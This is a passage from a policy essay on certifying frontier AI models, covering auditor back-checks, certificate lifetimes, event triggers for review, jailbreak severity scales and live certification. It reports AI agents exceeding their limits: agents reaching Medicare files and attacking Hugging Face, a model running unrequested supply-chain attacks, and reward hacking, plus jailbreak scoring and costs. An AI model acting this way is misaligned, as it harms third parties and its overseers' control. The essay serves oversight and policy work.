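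Independent payment is easy to arrange for such rich companies. A regulator could charge each developer a levy and pay the auditors from it. The flat fee used in Gujarat would need changing, though, because it covered a known list of measurements. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no natural stopping point, so an auditor on a flat fee would save money by stopping early. The levy should pay for computing separately, and the regulator should set a minimum budget.

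Back-checks would probably transfer best. A second team, perhaps from a government institute such as AISI, could repeat a random fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones. The model's weights stay the same between the two visits, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day, so a large disagreement between the teams would be better evidence about the auditors. It would not always mean someone had been dishonest, because a model's answers vary and some testers are better at drawing out its abilities.

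For this reason, copying Gujarat's bonus for matching the back-check would be a mistake. An auditor who found that Heron could help with a weapon would lose the bonus if the second team missed it. Auditors should lose pay for missing dangers that the second team found, but not for finding more.

The second team could also test for decoupling, for example by picking 20 classifier changes at random from the developer's logs and tracing each one back to its safety test and approvals. A developer can tidy up its forms before an announced audit, but it would be much harder to invent a consistent history for every change that might be picked.

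There is less evidence that unannounced visits work than their popularity suggests. Their effect in the supply-chain study could have been due to chance, and in Gujarat they were only one of several changes made together. They are still worth including, because they cost little and PIP was able to prepare for every one of its certifier's visits. An AI developer that could be visited at any time has to keep its records in order all year.

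Someone also has to act when a back-check exposes a bad auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Congress provided for that board in 2002. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation at the time, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

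Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify auditors, but until the experiment it had no regular back-checks to show which of them deserved it. Even with good back-checks, an AI regulator that disqualified one of four firms would remove a quarter of the country's audit capacity, possibly just before several certificates came up for renewal. The regulator would therefore need smaller penalties that it was willing to impose, such as a lower fee or the loss of the next assignment.

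## How long should a certificate for a frontier model last?

Certificates for factories, medical devices and the EU's high-risk AI systems usually last three to five years, but most frontier models would be retired before a certificate that long came up for renewal. A one-year limit would fit them better, even though more frequent renewals would take up more of the time of the few people who can audit these models. Without other checks, the certificate could still be wrong for much of the year.

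### How long models stay in service

The table shows how long nine models have been or will be available through their developer's API, which lets customers' own software use a model. The end dates come from OpenAI's list of retirements as of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and Google's release notes. Most of the release dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from Epoch AI.

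| Model | Released | End date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
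| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |

None of these models would have reached the end of a three-year certificate issued at release, and only GPT-4o would have reached the end of a two-year one. The table over-represents short-lived models because it excludes models with no end date. For example, OpenAI was due to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its release, but has not announced when it will remove the model from the API. Anthropic gives an earliest possible retirement date for each of its active models, generally a year after release.

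Models lose their lead much faster than they leave the market. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of capabilities for about a year from March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. A certifier who wanted to assess every new leader would have to start an assessment about every seven weeks, although losing the lead doesn't make a model's certificate false.

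### What a fixed interval can achieve

A simple calculation shows how much a shorter period helps. Suppose that events which invalidate a certificate arrive at random, r times a year on average, and that nobody notices them until the renewal audit, which takes place every T years and finds them all. The chance that no such event has happened t years after an audit is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole period gives the share of time for which the certificate is true, and the rest is the share for which it is false:

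expected share of time false = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

With two events a year and yearly renewal, rT is 2, and the certificate is false 57% of the time. The last column of the next table assumes that event-triggered reviews catch 80% of events at once and that the developer fixes them immediately. Only the other 20% wait for renewal, so r falls from 2 to 0.4 a year.

| Time between renewals | False, with renewal only | False, with triggers as well |
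|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 88% | 50% |
| 1 year | 57% | 18% |
| 6 months | 37% | 9% |
| 3 months | 21% | 5% |

Yearly renewal with good triggers does slightly better than quarterly renewal without them, and needs a quarter as many scheduled audits. A regulator willing to accept a certificate that is false 10% of the time would need renewals about every 39 days without triggers, or every six months with them.

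The rate of two events a year and the 80% figure are both invented, because nobody has measured either for a frontier model. If invalidating events came four times a year, a six-month certificate would be false for the same share of the time as the yearly one in the table. The figures for a four-year certificate assume that the model lasts four years. With renewal only, a model retired after 16 months would have a false certificate for 65% of its life, rather than 88%.

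Other assumptions are too generous. If each triggered review and fix takes a month, the yearly figure with triggers rises from 18% to about 27%. Events can also affect many models at once, as when one jailbreak works against several companies' safeguards. This doesn't change the average for any one certificate if each review takes the same time as before, but in practice auditors would have a queue, so each certificate would stay false for longer.

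The formula also assumes that problems arrive at a steady rate. The recall data for AI-enabled medical devices suggest that problems tend to come early, which favours a shorter first period. A new model could have a six-month certificate, followed by one-year certificates if the first renewal goes well. A model that lasts 16 months would then need one renewal audit, the same number as if it had one-year certificates from the start.

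Facchini wants changes to the model, rather than a fixed interval, to trigger new audits. Changes should be the main trigger, but customers and regulators can miss them, as Google's redirect showed, so a certificate also needs an end date.

### The 47-day certificate

Websites already use certificates with much shorter lives. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks the site's TLS certificate, a file in which an approved issuer confirms that the site's operator controls its domain name. Rules from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, limit how long these certificates can last. The first version allowed 60 months.

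The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* cut the maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. The limit will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* still gave the same phases in November 2026, so the timetable appears secure.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour of the change, five abstentions and no votes against, along with support from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The ballot gives two reasons that apply equally well to AI models. First, a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and those facts are more likely to have changed as time passes. Second, revocation is unreliable. Issuers must already revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but they don't always do so, and a browser can't always reach the services that list revoked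 certificates. An expiry date works without anyone having to send or receive a warning.

Such short periods are practical only because computers can do the checking. From 2029, an issuer may rely on a domain check for only 10 days, so it will have to repeat the check for almost every new certificate. DigiCert's *47-Tage-TLS-Zertifikate*, a guide from one of the issuers, says that this would be very hard by hand but no problem once automated. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* strongly recommends that people who renew certificates by hand switch to ACME, a protocol for automatic issue and renewal.

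No similar protocol can replace an expert who spends two weeks trying to get weapons advice out of Heron. An automatic renewal could confirm that Heron's weights and settings match the certified ones, that it still blocks a list of known attacks, and that its developer has no unresolved incident. Comparing the weights and settings would catch the March, May and August changes. The test of known attacks would catch July's jailbreak only after someone added it to the list, and the renewal would miss the October and December events. A 47-day certificate renewed this way would always have a recent date, but the evidence about weapons would keep getting older.

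The web system deals with this partly by setting different periods for different things. A root certificate, which identifies an issuer, lasts about 8 to 25 years. An independent auditor examines the issuer at least once a year, and the certificates the issuer sells to websites will soon last only weeks. An AI scheme could similarly combine a three-year certificate for the developer's processes, a yearly expert review of each model, and an automatic monthly check that customers are still getting the model the experts reviewed.

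TLS expiry also works because browsers warn users about expired certificates or block the page. An expired AI certificate would have no such effect unless the customer's software checked for expiry. This shouldn't be difficult, since OpenAI already lets customers' programs read a model's planned shutdown date, and a certificate's end date could appear in the same place.

The CA/Browser Forum also requires issuers to plan for revoking many certificates at once. The plan must set out when it takes effect, how the issuer will reach customers and how quickly it will replace certificates, and the issuer must test it every year. AI certifiers would need a similar plan for a jailbreak that works on many models.

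### One version, a family or the whole company

The right period also depends on what the certificate covers. Certifying each version separately is the most precise option, but it takes a lot of work. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between 24 November 2025 and 28 May 2026, about one every two months. A certifier starting from scratch each time would probably still be assessing one version when the next came out.

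A certificate for a family of models would avoid much of this repetition. The certifier would assess the first version fully and set limits on how far later versions could differ from it. For example, a new version of Heron could join if the following were true:

- It completes no dangerous task that the original failed.
- Its safeguards block at least as many attacks.
- It has no new tools.

The certifier should test both versions with the best methods available at the time, since otherwise better elicitation could look like a change in the model. A version that joins the family should take the family's existing expiry date. If each new version reset that date, a company could keep a family certified for years without another full review.

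The limits have to depend on test results because model names are a poor guide to how much the models have changed. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.1, released three months later, scores 149.8. GPT-5.2 came out only four weeks later and scores 153.8, and GPT-5.5 scores 158.6. The uncertainty ranges for these scores are wide and overlap, and the index measures general ability, not danger. Still, a certificate for "the GPT-5 family" would cover models that are probably much further apart in ability than their names suggest.

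A certificate for the developer's processes could reasonably last three years, with surveillance audits. It can't replace the model certificate, for the same reasons that an ISO 42001 certificate can't.

The last option is to let a certificate run until the model retires, but many models have no single retirement date. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eleven months before its shutdown in the API. OpenAI may also let some customers keep using a model after its API shutdown if they pay for dedicated capacity. Companies that host other developers' models set their own dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the end of Claude Opus 4 for 1 May, six weeks before Anthropic retired it.

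Retirement dates also change. In June 2026, Google listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September, it said it would keep serving its 2.5 models "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on 2 November that it would start sending requests for 2.5 Pro to newer models on 1 December. If a certificate had been set to expire when the model retired, its expiry date would have changed each time without anyone having to review the evidence again.

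It seems best to base a model certificate on an assessment of the whole model family, with a separate entry for each deployed version. Each entry should end when the developer withdraws that version or when the family's certificate expires, whichever comes first.

### Old models and open weights

An old model in the API may need less attention than a new one, because someone planning misuse can often find an equally capable model elsewhere. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. An attacker hindered by GPT-4.1's safeguards can download a stronger open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Using scarce experts' time to fully retest GPT-4.1 for weapons knowledge might therefore prevent very little harm.

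The argument has limits, because open models may be further behind in a particular dangerous skill than on a general index. A bank using an old model also needs to know that it handles customers' records safely, which has nothing to do with what an attacker could download. Once stronger open models are available, a certifier could reasonably shorten the misuse tests for an old model while keeping the yearly date and the tests that matter to customers.

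An older model can also lose its certificate without forcing every customer to leave at once. When Google restricted its 2.5 models in September, it stopped accepting new users but kept serving existing ones. A regulator could apply the same rule for a fixed time after a certificate lapses.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it after a hosting service drops it. Snowflake, for example, scheduled the removal of OpenAI's two open-weight models for May 2026, nine months after their release, but existing copies will still run. The expiry of a certificate can therefore influence only law-abiding users, such as a hospital that runs the model on its own computers.

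An end date arguably matters more for those users than for users of a hosted model, because no developer will switch their model off when it becomes outdated. But it isn't clear who would apply for renewal. The original developer may have lost interest, and a small hosting company may not be able to afford an assessment. Hosts could share the cost of a single assessment of the weights, since they can prove by fingerprint that they run identical files. Each host would then need only a cheaper check of its own safeguards and tools.

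### The costs of a short period

Demand for auditors could grow quickly. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic listed 15 active models and two more awaiting retirement. Reviewing all 17 every quarter would mean 68 reviews a year for one company, compared with 17 if reviews were yearly. A frontier scheme would leave out some of these models because they are small, but other developers would also have models to review.

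If the number of auditors doesn't grow with the number of reviews, each review gets less time, and reviewing more often can make certificates slightly less reliable. Suppose a thorough yearly review finds every problem that the triggers missed, while a rushed half-yearly review finds only half of them. With 0.4 such problems a year, a model that lasts 18 months would have a false certificate about 15% of the time under the yearly plan and 16% under the half-yearly one.

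Frequent renewal also favours large developers. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs much the same whether the model earns $10 million a year or $10 billion, so each review would be a far heavier burden for a small company with one model. Fees based on revenue would spread the cost more fairly, but they would not give a small company the staff to prepare for another audit every few months.

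Some developers would respond by retiring older models sooner. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of maintaining public access as the company's reason for retiring models, and a renewal fee would add to that cost. Losing a model can matter a great deal to customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time to switch and preferred the old model.

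A developer could also retire a model just before a review it expected to go badly. That would be fine if the problem disappeared with the model, but the successor may have the same weakness, as the persistent bias in Facchini's audits suggests. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, and a company that replaces its models that quickly might never reach a renewal audit, even if it isn't trying to avoid one. The certifier should test the successor for any unresolved problems found in the old model before certifying it.

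## Which events should trigger a review?

Yearly renewal works only if something else catches most of the problems that arise between renewals. Eight kinds of event should trigger a review of a frontier model's certificate. These events are fairly easy to describe, but making sure the certifier hears about them is harder. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government twelve weeks later.

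### Eight triggers

The table lists a suggested threshold and deadline for each event. These figures are only starting points, and no regulator has adopted them. Each deadline runs from the first sign of trouble, which prevents the delay that a slow investigation can cause under the American aviation rule.

| Event | First sign | Who probably sees it first | Possible threshold | Tell the certifier within | First response |
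|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to weights, safeguards, tools or access | New fingerprint or setting | Developer | Any change outside limits agreed at certification | Before release | Test whatever the change could affect |
| New capability finding | Test result well above the certified one | Evaluators and researchers | Model does something the certificate says it can't | 3 days | Repeat the test with safeguards on |
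| Jailbreak | Private report or forum post | Outside researchers | Works on most harmful requests in a field, or gives experts new help | 1 day | Compare with freely available models, then tighten classifiers |
| Incident or near miss | Unexplained access, damage or alarm | Victim or developer | Any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, even if harmless | 1 day | Save the logs and identify the models involved |
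| Misuse | Suspicious accounts or a police inquiry | Developer's threat analysts | Safeguards failed against a harm the certificate covers | 7 days | Search for other accounts doing the same |
| Theft of weights | Unusual transfer, or a copy for sale | Security staff or intelligence agencies | Reasonable suspicion | 1 day | Reassess the weights without safeguards |
| Loss of monitoring | Missing logs or a sudden drop in alarms | Developer's engineers | Coverage below the certified level for a day | 1 day | Restore it, or limit the uses it covered |
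| Change outside the model | Equally capable open model, or a new service | Anyone | A barrier the certificate relied on has gone | 30 days | Recheck the certificate's assumptions |

Changes to the model are the simplest trigger to operate, because the developer knows about them in advance and the certifier can compare fingerprints. For Claude Mythos Preview, comparing fingerprints could have exposed the mismatched checkpoints about five weeks before AISI published its tests of the stronger checkpoint (reported in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

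Developers have already written thresholds for capability findings. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how its members set capability levels that trigger extra scrutiny or safeguards. Crossing one of these levels should start a review. But a model could become much more dangerous without reaching the next level, so the claim in the certificate is a better threshold.

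Outsiders can supply some of these findings. On 1 December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, including tests of "reward hacking", where a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The five models with the lowest rates reward-hacked between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. If a certified model's rate rose from 0.7% to 9.5%, its certifier should probably ask why. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also tests models privately for AI companies.

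Near misses should trigger a review because the next similar event may cause harm. Developers sometimes take them into account already. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), cyber incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend.

The misuse threshold for a review has to be higher than a single banned account. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only a subset of its bans, but they come to about 16 a week. A ban may also show that the safeguards worked, so the certifier needs to hear about cases where the model helped with the misuse before anyone stopped the user.

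A sudden change in the kind of misuse could be more informative than the number of bans. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but found that the catalogue had no entries for the behaviours that distinguished the most dangerous users. A trigger that only counted catalogue entries would miss these behaviours, so an analyst has to be able to start a review on judgement alone.

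Theft of the weights is an unusual trigger because the certificate for the hosted product may remain true. Heron's classifiers would still protect its ordinary customers, but the thief would be running a copy without classifiers, and suspending the hosted product would not affect that copy. A useful review would assess how much harm someone could do with the unprotected weights, and whether certification originally depended on nobody else getting them.

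If monitoring fails, it may flag fewer problems, which can look like an improvement. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its agents sends about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. If a similar system at Heron's developer suddenly sent only five, the agents might have improved or the monitor might have broken. A certificate that relies on monitoring should state how much activity the monitor must cover, so that an engineer can tell when coverage falls short.

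An equally capable open model can strengthen or weaken the case for Heron's certificate. It makes a jailbreak of Heron less useful to attackers, who can get the same help elsewhere. But if Heron's safety case assumed that banks would face few attackers with such a model, that assumption is now wrong. Neither possibility justifies restricting Heron before somebody has checked the safety case.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

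The certifier needs a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, because if every jailbreak triggered a full review, reviews would start on the first day. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, within six hours of starting to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published in June after a reported jailbreak had led the US government to restrict the model, proposes four criteria for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks:

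- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

Suppose Heron's developer receives reports of two findings. In Finding A, a specialist firm spends three months and a large computing budget on a jailbreak, then reports it privately. Using the jailbreak, an expert can guide Heron through many attempts until it carries out several unrelated kinds of attack as well as it would without safeguards. In Finding B, a post on a popular forum lets any beginner use Heron to find one old software flaw that free scanners already detect.

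Anthropic's June proposal gave no numbers. The figures in the next table use the Frontier Model Forum's later 0-to-3 scale, which has almost the same four criteria.

| Criterion | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High (3) | None (0) |
| Breadth | High (3) | Low (0) |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low (0) | High (3) |
| Discoverability | Low (0) | High (3) |
| Simple total | 6 | 6 |

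A simple total makes the findings look equally serious, which is wrong. Anthropic addressed this in July with a fuller draft that has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Under this draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so Finding B is CJS-0 however many people have read the post. For other jailbreaks, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

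Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain is rated CJS-0.

The Frontier Model Forum's version also gives capability gain the most weight, using it as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

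These scores can go out of date too. If someone leaked Finding A, its discoverability would rise from 0 to 3 that day. Capability gain can fall just as quickly, because both scales measure it against whatever attackers can already use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today the same behaviour would rate CJS-0, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

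A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a certifier also has to know whether the certificate is true. By 2028, free models may be able to do everything in Finding A. The finding would then score zero even if Heron's developer had never fixed it, but a certificate stating that Heron's classifiers block such requests would still be false. The certifier should correct the claim whatever the score, and use the score to decide how urgently to act.

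Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A certifier that waited for such attacks would start its review far too late. A credible report of such a jailbreak should trigger a review before anyone uses it, and the time spent confirming the severity should count towards the deadline.

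*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, a 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. It argues that CVSS scores are a poor guide to what needs fixing because they ignore whether attackers are using a flaw and what it would let them reach. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. This criticism applies to certification too, since Finding A would be worse after August, when Heron gained a code terminal, but the finding's score might not change.

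CNAS's alternative partly fixes this. One of its four criteria is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or a lengthy task that an agent carries out alone. The others are how many subjects the jailbreak covers, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being rated would own the scale. It would prefer the work to join a scoring system that OWASP, a software-security organisation, is developing. The essay's author discloses being a founding member of that project, but the objection is still a good one, because a developer can agree to a fair scale and then score its own jailbreaks leniently.

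A certifier could assess at least the breadth of a jailbreak with a test that leaves little room for judgement. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost of finding one above $14,200.

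A certificate could include a minimum cost of this kind, and a review would start whenever a repeat of the search got below it. But passing the search gives limited reassurance. Five days after FAR.AI's announcement, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which itself describes its standard as a floor.

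### The triggers in 2026

The incident trigger should have fired on 18 June, when the agent reached the Medicare files. In practice, it could not have fired until OpenAI found out in August, unless somebody in Australia had noticed the access first. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore took between six and eleven weeks to notice the access, and then between ten days and almost six weeks to report it, depending on when in August it noticed. A one-day reporting deadline would have removed nearly all of the second delay but none of the first, which was more than half of the total. To shorten the first delay, a certifier would have to require developers to search their agents' logs regularly for unauthorised access, and check that they do.

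OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. In the four days between, nobody could have matched the victim's report to a particular model's certificate.

A certifier could have used those four days to ask every developer to search its logs and answer within a day. It could do the same whenever a victim reports an attack that looks like the work of AI agents. Most developers would find nothing, but the search would be a small burden compared with an attack that went on unnoticed.

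It is less clear which certificate the review would have covered. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, which would have had no certificate to suspend. But the attack was strong evidence about how OpenAI isolates its tests, so it would have put any certificate for the company's processes in doubt. It should also have prompted checks on released models with similar training. A trigger limited to incidents involving the certified model would not have led to a review of either the processes or the released models.

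The news about GPT-6 Astra came from an evaluator, the UK's AISI. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI gave a pre-release version of the model tasks in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task.

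AISI published this on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. A certifier that had received the results before the release would have included them in its first assessment, whereas one that learned of them on publication would have had to review a model already in use. Evaluators should therefore send serious findings to the certifier when they send them to the developer, without waiting to publish.

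The first response should have been to repeat the test with the classifiers on, since customers don't use Astra without them. The result might not have been much better. If the user's request is innocent, a classifier that screens for harmful requests has nothing to detect, so the protection would depend on whether the classifier could detect what the model was doing.

The same finding should have prompted a review of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate of 6.3% seems low only next to Astra's, and customers had been using Sol since July. If Sol's certificate had included a claim that the model stays within the limits of its task, that rate would have been enough to reopen the certificate. A trigger that applied only to the newest model would have missed this.

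### False alarms

The June report about Claude Fable 5 may have been a false alarm. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, so the capability gain was close to zero by Anthropic's own criteria.

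Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor but admits it knows very little about the details. CNAS, writing before the government lifted the restrictions, described the severity as contested and noted that officials regarded the source as highly credible. Anthropic was also judging its own product, but an independent certifier could have quickly repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models before anyone decided what to do about Fable 5.

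Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak got a slightly worse product. Under the first trigger, the new classifier would need checking, although a change plan agreed in advance could keep that check short.

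A simple rule helps to separate the decision to review from the decision to restrict. Let p be the chance that a report is right, H the harm that acting on it would prevent if it is right, and c the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

p × H > c

Suppose H is $100 million. A review that costs $200,000 is worthwhile if the report has more than a 0.2% chance of being right, while a suspension that costs customers $50 million is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. The certifier should therefore review many reports that are probably wrong, but suspend a model in response to very few of them. For a harm as large as a pandemic, even a small chance that the report is right could justify a suspension.

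The calculations assume that acting prevents the harm entirely and that auditors are available. If auditors are scarce, the calculations should also account for the other problems they could have examined instead. Anthropic's monitoring uses an automated second stage to filter out false positives before researchers read the remaining 50 or so runs a week. A certifier could save auditors' time in a similar way by having one person check within a day whether each report is reproducible and contradicts anything in the certificate, and passing only those that meet both criteria to a full team.

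California will face this problem as incident reports arrive under SB 53. Deciding how to triage them is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

Certifiers should also publish how often their triggers are false alarms. If 95 of 100 reviews find nothing, the threshold may be too low, or it may be about right if the other five found serious problems. A certifier that found a problem in every review would almost certainly be starting too few reviews.

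### Reports that never arrive

Most of the triggers depend on someone reporting bad news against their own interests. A developer that does so may face lawsuits, lost customers and an expensive review. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer could therefore be better off legally if it never acknowledged a report.

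Outside researchers have trouble finding somewhere to report problems. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and that he received only an automated reply. Both authors find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, but a company could easily produce or dispute such an email.

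Researchers admitted to the programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has fixed. As written, the agreement would also stop a researcher from telling the certifier that a certificate was false. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Certification could require developers to exempt reports to the certifier from their confidentiality terms.

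Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, alert the affected developers at once and publish how long each fix took. CNAS would instead have two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive the reports and reproduce the jailbreaks. A government body can more easily share secrets about weapons, but some researchers may hesitate to give it a working attack. The certifier could work with either, as long as the certifier automatically received a copy of any report that affected a certificate.

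The certifier could also check whether developers pass on what they know. Suppose it hires a researcher to find a jailbreak in Heron and submit it through the developer's public form, without revealing who paid for the work. The developer should tell the certifier within a day. If the certifier has heard nothing after two weeks, it can no longer assume that a lack of reports from the developer means there was nothing to report. This applies the Gujarat back-check to reporting, and it doesn't depend on a leak or whistleblower.

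Developers should be penalized mainly for failing to report problems. If a developer loses its certificate whenever it reports a jailbreak, it will report fewer of them. A developer that reports a problem promptly and has a workable fix should usually keep its certificate while the certifier checks the fix. If the developer hid the problem for a month, it should not keep the certificate during that check, because its other assurances are now less believable.

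### Harms too sudden for a trigger

The attack on Hugging Face ended three days before the company disclosed it and a week before OpenAI traced it. A review at that point would have been too late to stop the attack, though it could have helped prevent the next one. Other harms could happen even faster. An agent can delete a company's records in minutes, and one conversation may give somebody the missing step in making a weapon. The first visible sign of that weapon might be an attack months later.

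Shorter deadlines don't help when the harm happens before there is anything to report. Protections have to be in place beforehand, such as limits on which systems an agent can reach or a rule that it can't delete anything without a person's approval. For each serious harm, a certifier should ask whether anyone would have time to notice it and respond. If not, the certifier shouldn't issue a certificate that relies on event-triggered review to control that harm.

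## Can a certificate state the conditions under which it lapses?

A certificate could list the facts it depends on and lapse as soon as one of them stops being true. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification. It should catch many problems sooner than yearly renewal would, and a safety standard for self-driving vehicles already requires some of the mechanisms it needs. But no developer appears to have used it for a frontier model, and much of the necessary data would come from the developer.

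### How a live certificate would work

A live certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, such as through an app or an API. It would also define a material change, meaning one large enough that the evidence may no longer support the certificate. The certifier would keep a current record of whether each condition holds. If one failed, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate before reviewing it. The 737 MAX's approval, by contrast, stood until officials decided to act.

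Brundage and colleagues propose three speeds of checking that would apply here: periodic for governance; event-triggered for training runs, releases and incidents; and continuous for the API's behaviour, settings and use. Developers would warn auditors of coming changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

The hard part is deciding how much of the evidence a change affects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration behind it, an expiry date and the components it depends on. The effect of a change on a piece of evidence then depends on the size of the change and how important the changed component is to that evidence.

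| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

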